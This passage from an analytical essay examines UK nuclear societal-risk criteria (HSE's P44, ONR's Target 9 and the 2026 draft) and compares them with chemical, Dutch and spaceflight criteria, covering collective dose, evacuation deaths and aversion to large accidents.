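P44 proved hard to apply. The number of deaths was not simply related to the size of a release, and some sites held mainly other radioactive materials, for which nobody had agreed the equivalent quantities. HSE commissioned research on these problems, but the research produced no satisfactory conclusion.

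HSE reconsidered the target when it revised its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* in 2006. In the foreword, the chief inspector, Mike Weightman, explained that HSE's 2001 document on risk had not dealt with some societal concerns specific to nuclear power, and that HSE had since developed its thinking. An ONR annex on the basis of the targets describes three options that HSE considered. It could estimate the number of deaths from radiation, estimate how far an accident would force the authorities to extend the emergency planning area around the site, or combine the two.

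HSE commissioned the Health Protection Agency, then the government's adviser on radiation, to study how these measures would work at particular UK sites. HSE chose the count of deaths based on that research. It found too little technical support for a target based on emergency measures.

*The new safety assessment principles*, an account of the revision by the consultancy Risktec, reports that the inspectorate held a seminar for the industry in January 2007. The inspectorate said there that the new principles mostly combined the 1992 edition with its existing guidance, but conceded that the numerical criteria had changed. HSE now called all of them except the legal limits "targets". In 1992, "BSL" had stood for "basic safety limit", and a proposed plant had to meet it before HSE would consider granting a licence.

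Although the frequencies are the same, Target 9 can be either stricter or looser than P44. A reactor with a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of a large release exceeds the BSL of P44 at any site. If the release would kill 100 people in 40% of weather conditions, the frequency for Target 9 is 1 in 125,000 pa and the reactor passes. At a more populous site where the share is 80%, the frequency is 1 in 62,500 pa and the same reactor fails. Counting deaths brings back the dependence on nearby population that HSE had tried to minimise in 1992. This is appropriate for a measure of societal risk, but it makes the target a less direct test of the plant itself.

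Target 9 is also stricter for sites with several plants. P44 applied to each plant separately, so a site with four plants could have a total frequency of 4 in 100,000 pa. In 1992 HSE judged that a risk a few times higher at such a site would still be acceptable. Target 9 sets a total of 1 in 100,000 pa for all four plants together.

ONR revised the principles again in 2014, after the Fukushima accident. The chief inspector's report on the accident had found no significant gaps in the 2006 edition, and ONR kept the numbering of the principles. In January 2020, it corrected small errors and updated the references to legislation.

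### Comparison with the fifty-death point

Target 9 and HSE's fifty-death point are for accidents of different sizes, so comparing them requires assuming a slope. The fifty-death point is 1 in 5,000 per year, or 2 x 10^-4. Doubling the deaths to 100 halves the frequency to 1 x 10^-4 at a slope of -1, and quarters it to 5 x 10^-5 at a slope of -2.

| Assumption | What HSE's point allows for 100 or more deaths | How much stricter the nuclear BSL is |
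|---|---|---|
| Slope -1 | 1 in 10,000 pa | 10 times |
| Slope -2 | 1 in 20,000 pa | 5 times |
| No line, only the point | 1 in 5,000 pa | 20 times |

The last row is for a site whose possible accidents would all kill at least 100 people.

Aversion to large accidents can't plausibly explain the whole difference between the two figures. A straight line through both would have a slope of about -4.3, which would require accidents that kill ten times as many people to be roughly 20,000 times rarer. Neither regulator has proposed a slope that steep. The nuclear figure is stricter mostly because it applies to nuclear sites, not because it is for 100 deaths instead of 50.

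The lower boundaries differ in the same way. The second line in HSE's withdrawn chemical guidance allows accidents killing 100 or more people at a frequency of 1 in a million a year, which is ten times the nuclear BSO. The BSO equals the frequency that the Dutch line for industrial installations allows at 100 deaths, but the Dutch figure is an upper limit, whereas the BSO marks the bottom of the tolerable region.

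The comparison probably understates how strict the nuclear target is. Target 9 expressly includes people who die of cancer long after an accident, while HSE's proposal refers only to the deaths of 50 people "in a single event". If HSE meant immediate deaths, a nuclear site has to count many deaths that a chemical works with a similarly slow-acting poison could leave out.

### Whether ONR's reasons support the figure

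The only reason ONR gives for the frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year is that it is consistent with Barnes's finding. Its annex on the basis of the targets cites his conclusion but not his reasoning. The tolerability document, P44 and Target 9 all refer back to the same inquiry, so they are not three separate sources of support for the figure.

Barnes was considering a new power station at Hinkley Point, but Target 9 applies to every nuclear site, including old reactors and reprocessing plants. HSE, however, adopted Barnes's stricter limit for individual risk as a benchmark only for new nuclear stations. ONR does not explain why his figure for large accidents should apply more widely than his figure for individuals, though it gives inspectors some flexibility over older plants, which reduces the difference in practice.

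Barnes's finding also concerned accidents that kill between one hundred and several hundred people. Target 9 has no upper limit on the number of deaths, so the same frequency applies to an accident that kills many thousands. If 1 in 100,000 pa is the right boundary for the accidents Barnes described, it is too lenient for much larger ones, even if every death counts equally.

ONR says one advantage of Target 9 is that it has a similar form to the fifty-death point, since both give a frequency for accidents that kill at least a certain number of people. This similarity supports the choice to count deaths but not the frequency chosen, and ONR does not discuss the gap between the two figures.

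HSE's 1992 explanation of a different target may also explain that gap. A plant that just met its limits on doses to the public would have given a neighbour a risk of death of about 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of the general limit for the public. HSE attributed this partly to "the particular aversion which many people feel for nuclear risks" and partly to the extra risk from a plant's normal operation. The same aversion could justify a factor of ten in Target 9, but aversion to the source of a danger is separate from the question of whether 100 deaths at once are worse than 100 deaths one at a time.

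A better argument is that the target uses the number of deaths to stand in for other harm as well. A fire at a chemical works that kills 100 people may leave little lasting damage, whereas a release of radioactivity that kills 100 people may also contaminate farmland and force towns to evacuate. When this wider harm is counted, the nuclear accident is worse than a chemical accident with the same number of deaths, so the regulator has a reason to want it to be rarer. ONR has not estimated how much worse it would be, so the argument supports a stricter figure but does not show that it should be ten times stricter.

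The lower boundary, the objective in P44, has a different basis. HSE set it at 1 in 10 million pa because it judged that a future design of nuclear plant might reasonably achieve it, although the designs of the time might have difficulty. The broadly acceptable level for individual risk was based on the sort of risk that people ignore in daily life. Because the BSO for large accidents was based on what engineers might achieve instead, it is not evidence of what the public would regard as trivial.

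P44 failed because the relationship between a release and the deaths it causes is uncertain. Target 9 leaves this problem to operators, who have to estimate the deaths for their own sites. ONR considers that there is enough international agreement on methods, data and assumptions for them to do so. The task is at least better defined than it was in 1992, because an operator can use the weather and population of one real site, while HSE was looking for quantities that would be equivalent everywhere.

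### One threshold for accidents of every size

Target 9 shares a weakness with the fifty-death point. It limits only F(100), so an accident that kills 100,000 people counts the same as one that kills 100.

Suppose that one site's only severe accident would kill 100 people and has a frequency of 1 in 90,000 pa, while another's would kill 100,000 people and has a frequency of 1 in 110,000 pa. Only the first site exceeds the BSL, but the second has some 800 times as many expected deaths, about 0.9 pa compared with about 0.001 pa.

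The target does not distinguish an accident that kills hundreds of people from one that kills a whole city. This matters little if the target is used to pick out sites that need a closer look, because F(100) includes every larger accident, and a site cannot escape attention merely because its accidents would be very large. It matters more when inspectors use the BSL as the boundary of unacceptable risk, because a regulator would then want to know how many people an accident might kill.

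The ALARP duty makes up for some of this. At the same frequency, preventing an accident that kills 100,000 people is worth at least a thousand times as much as preventing one that kills 100, so the operator of the site with the larger potential accident would have to spend far more before it could call the cost grossly disproportionate. But the duty sets no frequency above which the larger accident is unacceptable regardless of the cost of preventing it.

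To supply one, ONR would have to add further points or choose a slope. A line of slope -1 through the BSL would allow 100,000 deaths at 1 in 100 million pa, and a line of slope -2 would allow them at 1 in 100 billion pa. ONR has not published either. It says it could in principle have added higher dose bands to Target 8, but doses that high would probably mean that an accident had affected many people, so it covers those accidents under Target 9 instead.

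The target also applies to one site at a time. If ten sites were each at the BSL, the national frequency of accidents that kill 100 or more people would be 1 in 10,000 pa. None of the nine targets limits this national frequency.

### The 2026 draft

ONR (2025) announced a new review of the principles in September 2025, and planned to use artificial intelligence to help with drafting and to publish the following summer. According to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026), ONR opened a public consultation on 27 July 2026, to close on 18 September, and expected to publish the final version in December, later than first planned. ONR (2026) consulted on the risk framework, among other subjects.

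ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* renames the targets "risk indicators", so Target 9 becomes Risk Indicator 9. The BSO becomes the "regulatory focus level" (RFL), ONR's name for a guide to where inspectors spend their effort. The indicator covers the "total risk of 100 or more fatalities due to exposure to ionising radiation", immediate or eventual, from accidents at the site. Deaths on and off the site still count. Both frequencies are unchanged, with the BSL at 1 x 10^-5 pa and the RFL at 1 x 10^-7 pa.

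The draft's chapter on the risk framework still describes these accidents as having regional or national consequences, but it no longer explains that the number of deaths is a proxy for environmental damage and clean-up costs. That explanation was one of the better arguments for holding nuclear sites to a stricter figure than chemical ones.

The draft is clearer about existing plants that exceed a BSL. ONR would let such a plant keep running only if the operator could show that no further reduction in risk was reasonably practicable in the short term. The inspector would also look for a clear plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible, and would otherwise consider action to shut down the plant or restrict its operation.

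ONR also has a principle on large releases, which it defines as those that would require protective measures off the site with no limit on their duration or area. Operators should show that such a release is physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely. The principle gives no frequency for "extremely unlikely", and ONR accepts that the full demonstration may be disproportionate for some facilities.

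ONR had not published the final version by early October 2026, so its inspectors were still using Target 9 from the 2014 edition.

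## Which deaths count in the nuclear target

Radiation can kill a person within weeks or cause a cancer that kills decades later, and Target 9 covers both kinds of death. Nobody can identify the cancer deaths individually, so an analyst must calculate them from the doses that people are likely to receive. The total depends on how far from the site and for how many years the analyst follows the radioactive material, and on whether the analyst counts very small doses.

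### Early deaths and later cancers

A very high radiation dose over a short time damages organs such as the bone marrow. Specialists call this harm deterministic because it follows reliably once the dose is high enough. ONR's *Radiological Analysis for Fault Conditions* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, gives a threshold for acute effects of around 0.1 gray to the whole body. One gray is a joule of radiation energy per kilogram of tissue. Doses above several gray are usually fatal.

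Lower doses raise a person's chance of developing cancer years later, but doctors cannot tell which cancers the radiation caused. Specialists call these cancers stochastic effects, meaning random ones. Specialists measure the doses in sieverts (Sv), a unit that adjusts the energy the body absorbs for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches.

ONR expects the deaths from a severe accident to come mainly from "very low doses to very large populations". Target 9 counts a worker who dies of radiation sickness within a month the same as a resident who dies of cancer 30 years later, though the worker probably loses many more years of life.

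Analyses of chemical plants usually count only prompt deaths and leave out people who die years later from lung damage or cancer. The analyst estimates the heat, blast or gas concentration at each distance from the accident and works out how many people it would kill at the time.

### How small doses add up to deaths

To estimate the cancers, analysts use the linear no-threshold assumption, which is that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small the dose. Half the dose carries half the risk, and only a dose of zero carries none. If r is the risk of fatal cancer per sievert, and d₁, d₂ and so on are the doses to each person, then

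expected deaths = r × (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + ...)

The sum in brackets is the collective dose, which analysts measure in person-sieverts.

For low doses, ONR uses a risk of 5.5% per sievert, from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose system of protection nearly all countries with nuclear power have adopted. At a rounder 5%, an accident needs a collective dose of 100/0.05, or 2,000 person-sieverts, to cause 100 deaths. At 5.5% it needs about 1,800. The assumption makes it irrelevant how many people share the dose:

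| People exposed | Dose to each person | Extra risk of fatal cancer for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 mSv | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 1 million | 2 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 70 million | 0.029 mSv | 1 in 700,000 | 100 |

People in the UK receive about 2.3 mSv a year on average from natural sources such as radon gas, rocks and cosmic rays. Each of the million people in the middle row therefore receives slightly less than an extra year's worth of background radiation. If an accident spread the same collective dose over the whole UK population of roughly seventy million, each person would receive less than five days' worth.

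No health survey could detect these deaths. The middle row has 100 extra deaths among a million people, but about 250,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone could easily move that number up or down by 400.

### What ONR tells inspectors to count

ONR wants operators to use their best estimate of the deaths in a Target 9 analysis, rather than a deliberately pessimistic one. It does not give a radius beyond which they may stop counting, but it warns inspectors about the limits of the models. The most widely used model, R91, describes the release as a plume that spreads smoothly downwind, and applies the weather at the site to the plume's whole path. ONR considers R91 reliable from about 100 metres to several tens of kilometres. Farther away, the weather is likely to differ from that at the site. R91 also removes material from the plume too quickly once it touches the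 ground, which would tend to understate doses far downwind. Many of the deaths that Target 9 counts could occur at these distances, so inspectors should check where and when the operator predicts deaths, and whether its software can predict them reliably.

ONR counts only deaths in the UK population. If a plume from a site on the east coast gave 1,500 person-sieverts to people in the UK and 3,000 to people on the continent, the expected deaths would be 75 in the UK and 150 abroad. The accident would fall below the threshold despite a total of 225 expected deaths. ONR bases the restriction on studies by the Health Protection Agency, but does not explain why deaths abroad should not count. It would be a weak defence to say that the target reflects what British society will tolerate in exchange for the benefits of nuclear power, because people abroad would bear some of the risk without receiving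 those benefits.

ONR also cuts off the calculation after 100 years. This makes little difference for iodine-131, which has a half-life of eight days. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years, so about a tenth of it would remain after a century. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so nearly all of it would remain. The limit could therefore leave out more of the harm that plutonium does to later generations.

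ONR regards the national and 100-year limits as implicit in Target 9, though it told inspectors in 2024 that advice on integration times was "evolving". The risk framework chapter of ONR's 2026 draft mentions neither limit. If ONR dropped both limits but kept the same frequencies, the target would become stricter because more accidents would reach 100 deaths.

The guide gives no dose below which operators should stop counting. It refers inspectors to the safety principles, the ICRP and the UK Health Security Agency. The invented release below shows how much the choice matters:

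| Group | People | Dose to each person | Collective dose (person-Sv) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the site | 5,000 | 100 mSv | 500 | 25 |
| Same region | 500,000 | 1 mSv | 500 | 25 |
| Rest of the country | 50 million | 0.02 mSv | 1,000 | 50 |
| All | | | 2,000 | 100 |

An operator that counts every dose puts this release in the hundred-death class. Leaving out doses below 0.1 mSv reduces the toll to 50, and leaving out doses below 10 mSv reduces it to 25. ONR uses thresholds for small doses elsewhere in its framework. It does not treat a fault as an accident if nobody off the site could receive more than 0.01 mSv, and its objective for a site's normal operation is a public dose of no more than 0.02 mSv a year. But ONR doesn't tell operators to use either number as a cut-off for Target 9.

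Evacuation, sheltering and bans on contaminated food can reduce the count. For Target 9, ONR lets operators take credit for both short-term and long-term measures if they can justify them. For Targets 7 and 8, which concern individuals off the site, operators may take credit only for long-term measures such as food bans and decontamination. They can include the chance that a measure fails. Suppose a food ban would cut the collective dose from 2,400 to 1,400 person-sieverts and has a 90% chance of working. The toll is 70 deaths if the ban works and 120 if it fails, so the release reaches the threshold only in the 10% of cases when the ban fails.

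ONR warns that operators should not use protective measures to get doses below a target. It also asks inspectors to examine assumptions about food, which may be the main source of long-term exposure. Fresh milk can be an important source in the UK, but analysts in France or Japan may treat it as insignificant. Software written for another country may contain a hidden assumption of this kind.

### Accidents close to the threshold

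ONR tells inspectors to apply the 100-death threshold flexibly and not to overlook an accident that would kill 99 people. It also tells them to consider how far an accident exceeds the threshold, since 1,000 deaths are less acceptable than 100 at the same frequency.

The weather makes borderline cases harder to judge. The earlier example of three invented releases counted each release only for the share of weather conditions in which at least 100 people die, giving a total frequency of 1.8 per million years. ONR also describes a simpler method, which counts a release's whole frequency if at least half of the weather conditions lead to more than 100 deaths, and otherwise counts none of it. This method gives a total of 2.3 per million years, because the medium release counts in full and the small one is not counted.

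Counting shares is more precise but can be misleading. ONR gives an example of two accidents whose most likely tolls are 60 and 70 deaths. Both exceed 100 only in unusual weather. The second is only slightly worse, yet it exceeds 100 deaths more than ten times as often. If the most likely tolls are 600 and 700, the two accidents exceed 100 deaths about equally often. ONR therefore suggests that inspectors also look at the peak and total numbers of deaths.

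### The UK EPR analysis

The UK EPR is the reactor EDF is building at Hinkley Point C. Its designers asked the British regulators to approve the design in general, so they had no local weather or population data for a full calculation. AREVA NP and EDF's *PCSR* (2012), the pre-construction safety report, describes the simpler method they used instead.

The companies had already modelled how often faults would damage the reactor core, and how the containment building around it would then behave. They grouped accidents that would release similar material in a similar way into "release categories". Each category had a frequency and an estimate of how much of the core's radioactive material would escape.

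The companies next estimated how large a release would have to be to kill 100 people. They took the results of earlier studies of British nuclear power stations, chose the site with the highest number of deaths, and allowed for the larger amount of radioactive material in an EPR core. They assigned a release to the hundred-death class if it exceeded any of these fractions of the core's contents:

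- 0.1% of the iodine group
- 0.01% of the caesium group
- 0.001% of the ruthenium group, together with 0.0001% of either the lanthanides or the cerium group

The companies expected few early deaths. Most of the toll would be "statistical deaths", which they calculated by adding low doses over very large populations. They set the fractions low enough to include some releases that would kill fewer than 100 people on average, but at least a few tens.

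The frequencies of the releases in the hundred-death class add up to 8.0 x 10^-8 per reactor per year, or once in 12.5 million years for each reactor. About 41% of this total comes from accidents in which the containment fails late and its sprays do not work. Early containment failures contribute about a fifth, ruptured steam generator tubes about 11%, and spent fuel pool accidents about 3%. Leaving out the two borderline categories would lower the total by less than 2%. About one in nine core-damage accidents in the model ends in the hundred-death class.

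In another chapter of the *PCSR* (2012), AREVA NP and EDF compare the total with the BSO of 1 x 10^-7 pa and conclude that the design is likely to meet it. They say the total is only approximate but consider their method pessimistic, and they promise a more detailed analysis for a real site.

The comparison is too favourable in one respect, because the total is for one reactor and Target 9 applies to a whole site. Hinkley Point C will have two reactors, which on the same figures would have a combined frequency of 1.6 x 10^-7 pa. This is above the BSO but only about a sixtieth of the BSL.

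The analysis also shows how difficult it is to count deaths before choosing a site. HSE had abandoned P44, its earlier target for large releases, partly because it could not relate the size of a release to the number of deaths, but the EPR's designers had to return to judging accidents by the size of the release. Their rules selected exactly the accidents in the highest dose band of Target 8, those that would give a child 500 metres downwind more than 1,000 mSv in seven days, so the frequency for Target 9 was the same as for that band. Target 9 added only a stricter BSO, one-tenth of the BSO for that band.

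### Whether tiny doses should count

The ICRP supplies the risk factor for these calculations. But in its 2007 recommendations, it described collective dose as a tool for comparing ways of protecting people, and warned against projecting cancer deaths from trivial doses to many people. ONR repeats this warning in the annex to its principles, where it calls adding up very low doses over long periods "inappropriate".

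One reason for the caution is the lack of evidence at low doses. The risk factors come from studies of highly exposed people, such as survivors of the atomic bombs and miners who breathed large amounts of radon. Applying them to a dose of 0.02 mSv goes far beyond the evidence from those studies. If such a small dose is harmless, the 50 deaths in the "rest of the country" row of the table above would not occur.

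The same arithmetic applied to natural radiation implies about 8,000 deaths in the UK each year, from a collective dose of 161,000 person-sieverts (seventy million people receiving 2.3 mSv each). This could be true, but nobody can check it by counting cancers. The hundred deaths in the target look small by comparison, although people may reasonably object more to a risk that a company imposes on them than to a natural one.

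Leaving out small doses, however, means treating them as harmless, and there is little direct evidence for that either. Small doses could cause deaths even if the victims cannot be identified. In the invented release, a cut-off of 0.1 mSv removes half of the predicted deaths. In the EPR analysis, where most of the deaths come from low doses, a high enough cut-off would remove most of the predicted harm.

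A cut-off can also reward operators for spreading a release over more people. Suppose that one release gives 0.2 mSv to each of 10 million people and another gives 0.05 mSv to each of 40 million. Both have a collective dose of 2,000 person-sieverts, but with a cut-off of 0.1 mSv the calculated death toll is 100 for the first and zero for the second.

Other parts of the calculation are uncertain besides the link between dose and cancer. In ONR's example of an iodine release from a reactor after a large pipe breaks, the uncertainty is a factor of 5 to 50 for the amount released, 10 for the spread through the air, 2 to 20 for the transfer into food, and only 3 for the conversion from dose to risk of death. But the factor of 3 leaves out the possibility that small doses do no harm, because ONR expresses these uncertainties with a log-normal distribution, in which the risk can be very small but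 never zero.

ONR's position is hard to apply. It expects most of the deaths in Target 9 to come from very low doses, but it tells operators not to calculate deaths from trivial doses and does not say at what dose "very low" becomes "trivial". Two operators could therefore analyse the same release and one report 50 deaths while the other reports 100.

The ICRP's caution is a good reason not to present the result as a forecast that 100 people will die, but a weaker reason to leave small doses out of Target 9, because inspectors use the count mainly to separate severe accidents from lesser ones. For that purpose, it matters more that every operator counts in the same way. ONR could publish a cut-off dose, or ask operators to break down the deaths by size of dose to show how many depend on the smallest doses.

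### Deaths from evacuation

Target 9 leaves out people who die because of the response to an accident rather than from radiation. The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011 showed how large this omission can be. More than 100,000 people left their homes, and around 50 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died during the hurried evacuation or soon afterwards. Local authorities in Fukushima Prefecture have since attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the hardships that followed the disaster, such as repeated moves and interrupted medical care. The United Nations committee that studies the effects of radiation has not found any harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation from the accident.

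The figure of 2,300 includes people who suffered because of the earthquake and tsunami as well as those who fled the radiation. But in neighbouring Miyagi, where the earthquake and tsunami killed several times as many people, the authorities recorded fewer than 1,000 deaths from later hardships. The nuclear evacuation and the long displacement after it probably account for much of the difference.

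Deaths caused by evacuation create a problem for Target 9 because operators can count the deaths that evacuation prevents. Suppose that a release would cause 120 cancer deaths if everyone stayed, and that an evacuation would prevent 40 of them but kill 60 frail patients. The evacuation would raise the total toll from 120 to 140. The Target 9 toll, however, would fall to 80 because it excludes the evacuation deaths, and the accident would no longer be classed as one that kills 100 or more people.

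When operators show that risks are ALARP, ONR expects them to consider an accident's wider effects, so deaths during an evacuation should still count. Including these deaths could change which measures look best. Sheltering at home or moving hospital patients more slowly might save more lives than a rapid evacuation, even if it led to higher radiation doses.

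## The case for weighing large accidents more heavily than their deaths

The evacuation around Fukushima led to deaths that would not have counted towards Target 9, and it emptied towns and closed businesses. Losses like these are one reason for multiple-fatality aversion, the view that one accident killing 100 people is worse than 100 accidents killing one each. People who hold this view claim that society loses more when the deaths come together, or has more reason to prevent them, not that a victim's life is worth more because others died at the same time. They make four main arguments, which regulators often treat as one although the arguments support different rules.

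### Four arguments for aversion

A large accident can destroy a community. In October 1966 a colliery tip slid onto the school in the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 116 children and 28 adults. Traffic killed far more children in Britain that year, but those deaths were spread across the country. Families bereaved by scattered deaths still have neighbours, friends and teachers to turn to, whereas after a disaster in one village many of those people are dead or grieving too. Rescue teams and hospitals that can cope with a few casualties a week may also be overwhelmed by hundreds in one night.

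A large accident causes losses besides the deaths. In 1992, HSE cited the Chernobyl disaster, which disrupted life nearby, deprived the country of a power plant and its electricity, and spread fear well beyond its borders. HSE thought people take many deaths in one accident more seriously than the same number of separate deaths partly because large accidents often bring such losses. After a large accident, people also ask who was responsible for safety and who should answer to the public for the failure, which they rarely do when an accident kills one person.

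Another argument is that a large accident is a sign that a hazard is out of control. If a plant has an accident in its tenth year that its designers expected once in a million years, their estimate was probably wrong, and similar plants are probably more dangerous than anyone thought. By contrast, people learn almost nothing about the roads from one more car crash. HSE noted that the accidents at Three Mile Island in the United States and at Chernobyl had made people ask whether the same could happen in Britain.

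Finally, people may simply prefer to avoid many deaths at once. HSE wrote in 1992 of "society's known extra aversion to multiple loss of life". Regulators already defer to other public preferences. For example, HSE sets a stricter limit for risks imposed on the public than for risks that workers run for pay. Supporters of giving large accidents extra weight can fairly argue that regulators should respect the preference about large accidents too, since the public bears the risk and pays for the precautions.

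### The Dutch line

The Dutch criterion for industrial installations has aversion built into its slope. It allows accidents with N or more deaths at a frequency of 0.001/N² pa. The table compares it with a line of slope -1 that starts from the same frequency at one death:

| Deaths, N or more | Dutch line, slope -2 | Slope -1 from the same start | Expected deaths pa from a single accident on the Dutch line |
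|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 pa | 1 in 10,000 pa | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million pa | 1 in 100,000 pa | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion pa | 1 in 1 million pa | 0.000001 |

If the slope were -1, the last column would be 0.001 in every row. The Dutch line allows a plant whose only possible accident would kill 1,000 people a hundredth of the expected deaths it allows a plant whose only possible accident would kill ten.

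TU Delft attributes the steeper slope to public aversion to large numbers of deaths. Even when a plant's risk is below the line, Dutch authorities have to explain why it is acceptable.

TU Delft also describes a rule from which the same slope follows. TAW, a Dutch advisory committee on flood defences, proposed that each type of hazard should satisfy this condition across the whole country:

E + kσ ≤ 100β

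E is the expected number of deaths per year, and the standard deviation, σ, measures how much the yearly toll varies around it. The number k sets the strength of the aversion, and TAW proposed a value of 3. The factor β is smaller for risks that people do not choose and gain little from.

Two systems can each cause 0.01 expected deaths a year, one with a 1 in 100 chance per year of killing one person and the other with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing 100. The standard deviation is about 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second, so expected deaths plus three standard deviations (E + 3σ) is 0.31 for the first and 3.01 for the second. On this measure, the system with the larger accident scores nearly ten times worse.

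To turn the rule into a criterion line, suppose that n independent sites each have one possible accident, which kills N people and has a frequency F. If the accident is rare, σ is about N√(nF) and E is small enough to ignore. The rule then becomes

F ≤ (100β / (k√n))² / N²

This is a line of slope -2. With 1,000 sites, k at 3 and β at 0.03, the squared term is 0.001, which is the height of the Dutch line. TU Delft notes the match, but this does not show that the Dutch government chose its line this way. The match also depends on β. TU Delft lists a β of 0.01 for individual risk from a factory, which would make the line one-ninth as high.

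The strength of the aversion, k, affects only the height of the line. If k were 1 instead of 3, the line would be nine times higher but just as steep. The slope comes from using the standard deviation, which measures how unpredictable the yearly toll is. A government might reasonably want to avoid years with very high death tolls without believing that each death matters more when others die too.

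TAW based its approach on accident statistics, assuming that the risks a society runs are those it has found acceptable. This assumption has the same weakness as HSE's inference from Canvey, because people may live with a risk they never agreed to.

### How UK regulators have treated large accidents

British regulators have acknowledged aversion to large accidents but have mostly left it out of their criterion lines. The transport committee of 1991 made no adjustment for it, and HSE later chose a slope of -1 for chemical sites. At 100 deaths, the Dutch line is a thousand times lower than HSE's. A factor of ten comes from its lower starting point and the other factor of 100 from its steeper slope.

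In 1992 HSE compared a nuclear accident that would kill between 100 and 1,000 people, immediately or eventually, with a disaster at Canvey Island that would cause more than 1,500 casualties. It judged them about equally serious, "taking everything into account". To allow for the nuclear accident's wider effects, HSE considered the land and buildings that radioactivity could make unusable, and the possibility that people dread death from radiation more than other deaths. It also considered that most of the victims would die of cancer years later.

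HSE made a similar comparison with the Thames Barrier, whose specification required that a freak tide overtop it less than once in 1,000 years. A flood in London would do enormous damage besides killing people. From the Barrier and Canvey, HSE inferred that 1 in 1,000 a year was perhaps the highest risk of a major disaster that society would tolerate, and that society might demand a lower risk where it had a choice, as with nuclear power. These comparisons are rough, but they include the wider harm in an accident's seriousness without giving the deaths a heavier weight.

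In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE gave more attention to the effect of accidents on public institutions, which it includes in its definition of societal concerns. HSE also recognised that "risk" had to cover ethical, economic and social considerations as well as physical harm. These are good reasons to test for large accidents separately, as the fifty-death point does, but they do not determine how much rarer an accident that kills 500 people should be than one that kills 50.

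### The spaceflight regulator

The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) licenses rocket launches and spaceports in the UK. Its staff guidance on risks to people who are not on board, *Assessing ALARP and acceptable risk* (2021), states that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each.

The CAA uses "societal risk" more broadly than HSE does. It includes many deaths at once, risks to particularly vulnerable people, such as children, and risks that inspire dread. HSE would class the last two as societal concerns. The CAA could therefore treat a launch that endangered one child as a societal risk, though it would not appear as a large accident on an FN curve.

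The CAA has two indicative thresholds for societal risk rather than a criterion line. It based them on HSE's proposals and on the criteria of other countries that launch rockets. The foreign societal risk criteria it lists are limits on expected casualties. The United States and Australia, for example, both set a limit of 1 in 10,000 per launch. But expected casualties take no account of aversion to large accidents. A launch with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming one person and a launch with a 1 in 1 million chance of harming 100 both have 0.0001 expected casualties.

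The CAA instead accounts for aversion to large accidents in the ALARP test. It tells its staff to consider societal risk when judging whether a cost is grossly disproportionate, although the courts have given no guidance on this. The greater the risk to individuals and the more severe a major accident would be, the higher the ratio of cost to benefit can be before the CAA considers the cost grossly disproportionate. The CAA has no formula for this ratio, so each applicant has to argue from the facts of their case.

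Another of the CAA's reasons for raising the ratio is that estimates of costs and benefits are imprecise, and a mistake does more harm when the risk is higher. This is an argument for caution about the estimates, and it would apply even if nobody minded whether deaths happened in one accident or several. It is strongest if applicants tend to underestimate the risk of large accidents. If they overestimate it just as often, the errors should roughly cancel out across many decisions.

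According to the CAA's *Spaceflight Regulatory Objectives* (2026), staff still check launch safety cases against a paper on ALARP principles and acceptable risk.

### Weighting deaths when valuing a safety measure

An analyst can also build in aversion to large accidents by counting an accident with N deaths as if it had N^a deaths, where a is greater than 1. If a were 1, every death would count the same. If a is 2, an accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 10,000 separate deaths, and one that kills 1,000 counts as much as a million.

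Consider a chemical plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an explosion that would kill 100 people. A blast wall costing £1 million would prevent all of those deaths for the plant's remaining 20 years. The analyst values preventing one death at £2 million and ignores discounting. Over 20 years the expected number of explosions is 0.002, so the wall is worth 0.002 × 100^a × £2 million:

| a | Deaths after weighting | Value of the wall |
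|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | £0.4 million |
| 1.2 | 251 | £1.0 million |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | £4 million |
| 2 | 10,000 | £40 million |

With no weight, the wall costs two and a half times what it is worth. At 1.2 it just about pays for itself, and at 2 it would be worth building at 40 times the price. A measure that prevented the same expected number of deaths, but in accidents that each kill one person, would be worth £0.4 million in every row.

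The other method is to leave the value at £0.4 million and raise the ratio of cost to benefit above which the regulator treats a cost as grossly disproportionate. If that ratio is two, the operator can refuse to build the wall. If the regulator raises it to ten because the accident is large, the operator must build the wall, and would have to do so at any cost up to £4 million. For an accident of this size, a ratio of ten has the same effect as setting a at 1.5 and requiring the operator to spend only up to the value of the benefit.

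The two methods give different results for accidents of other sizes. To match an exponent of 1.5, the ratio would have to be about three for an accident that kills ten people and about 32 for one that kills 1,000. Using both methods together would count the same aversion twice. With an exponent of 1.5 and a ratio of ten, the operator would have to spend up to £40 million on the wall.

The exponent corresponds to the slope of a criterion line. If a plant has one possible accident and the regulator limits the accident's frequency multiplied by N^a, the limit is a line of slope -a. The Dutch line has a slope of -2, so it implies an exponent of 2 for such a plant.

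### Overwhelmed hospitals and broken communities

If an accident overwhelms the hospitals, more people die, and an analyst should include the extra deaths in N. Suppose an explosion leaves 100 people with severe burns in a region that has 20 specialist beds, and that 10% of patients die if they get a bed and 40% if they don't. If the injuries happened one at a time, ten people would die. If they all happened on the same night, two of the patients with beds would die and 32 of those without, making 34. The analyst should therefore enter 34 deaths instead of ten. An analyst who then applied N^a would count the shortage of beds twice.

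The damage to a community is a separate harm and can be very great, but it depends on who dies as well as how many. An accident in a village of 500 may kill 50 people, a tenth of its population, while a plane crash may kill 50 people from 50 different towns. The weighting N^a treats both accidents the same. To reflect the harm to the village, an analyst would need to look at what share of its people died and what the survivors needed afterwards.

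### Losses beyond the deaths

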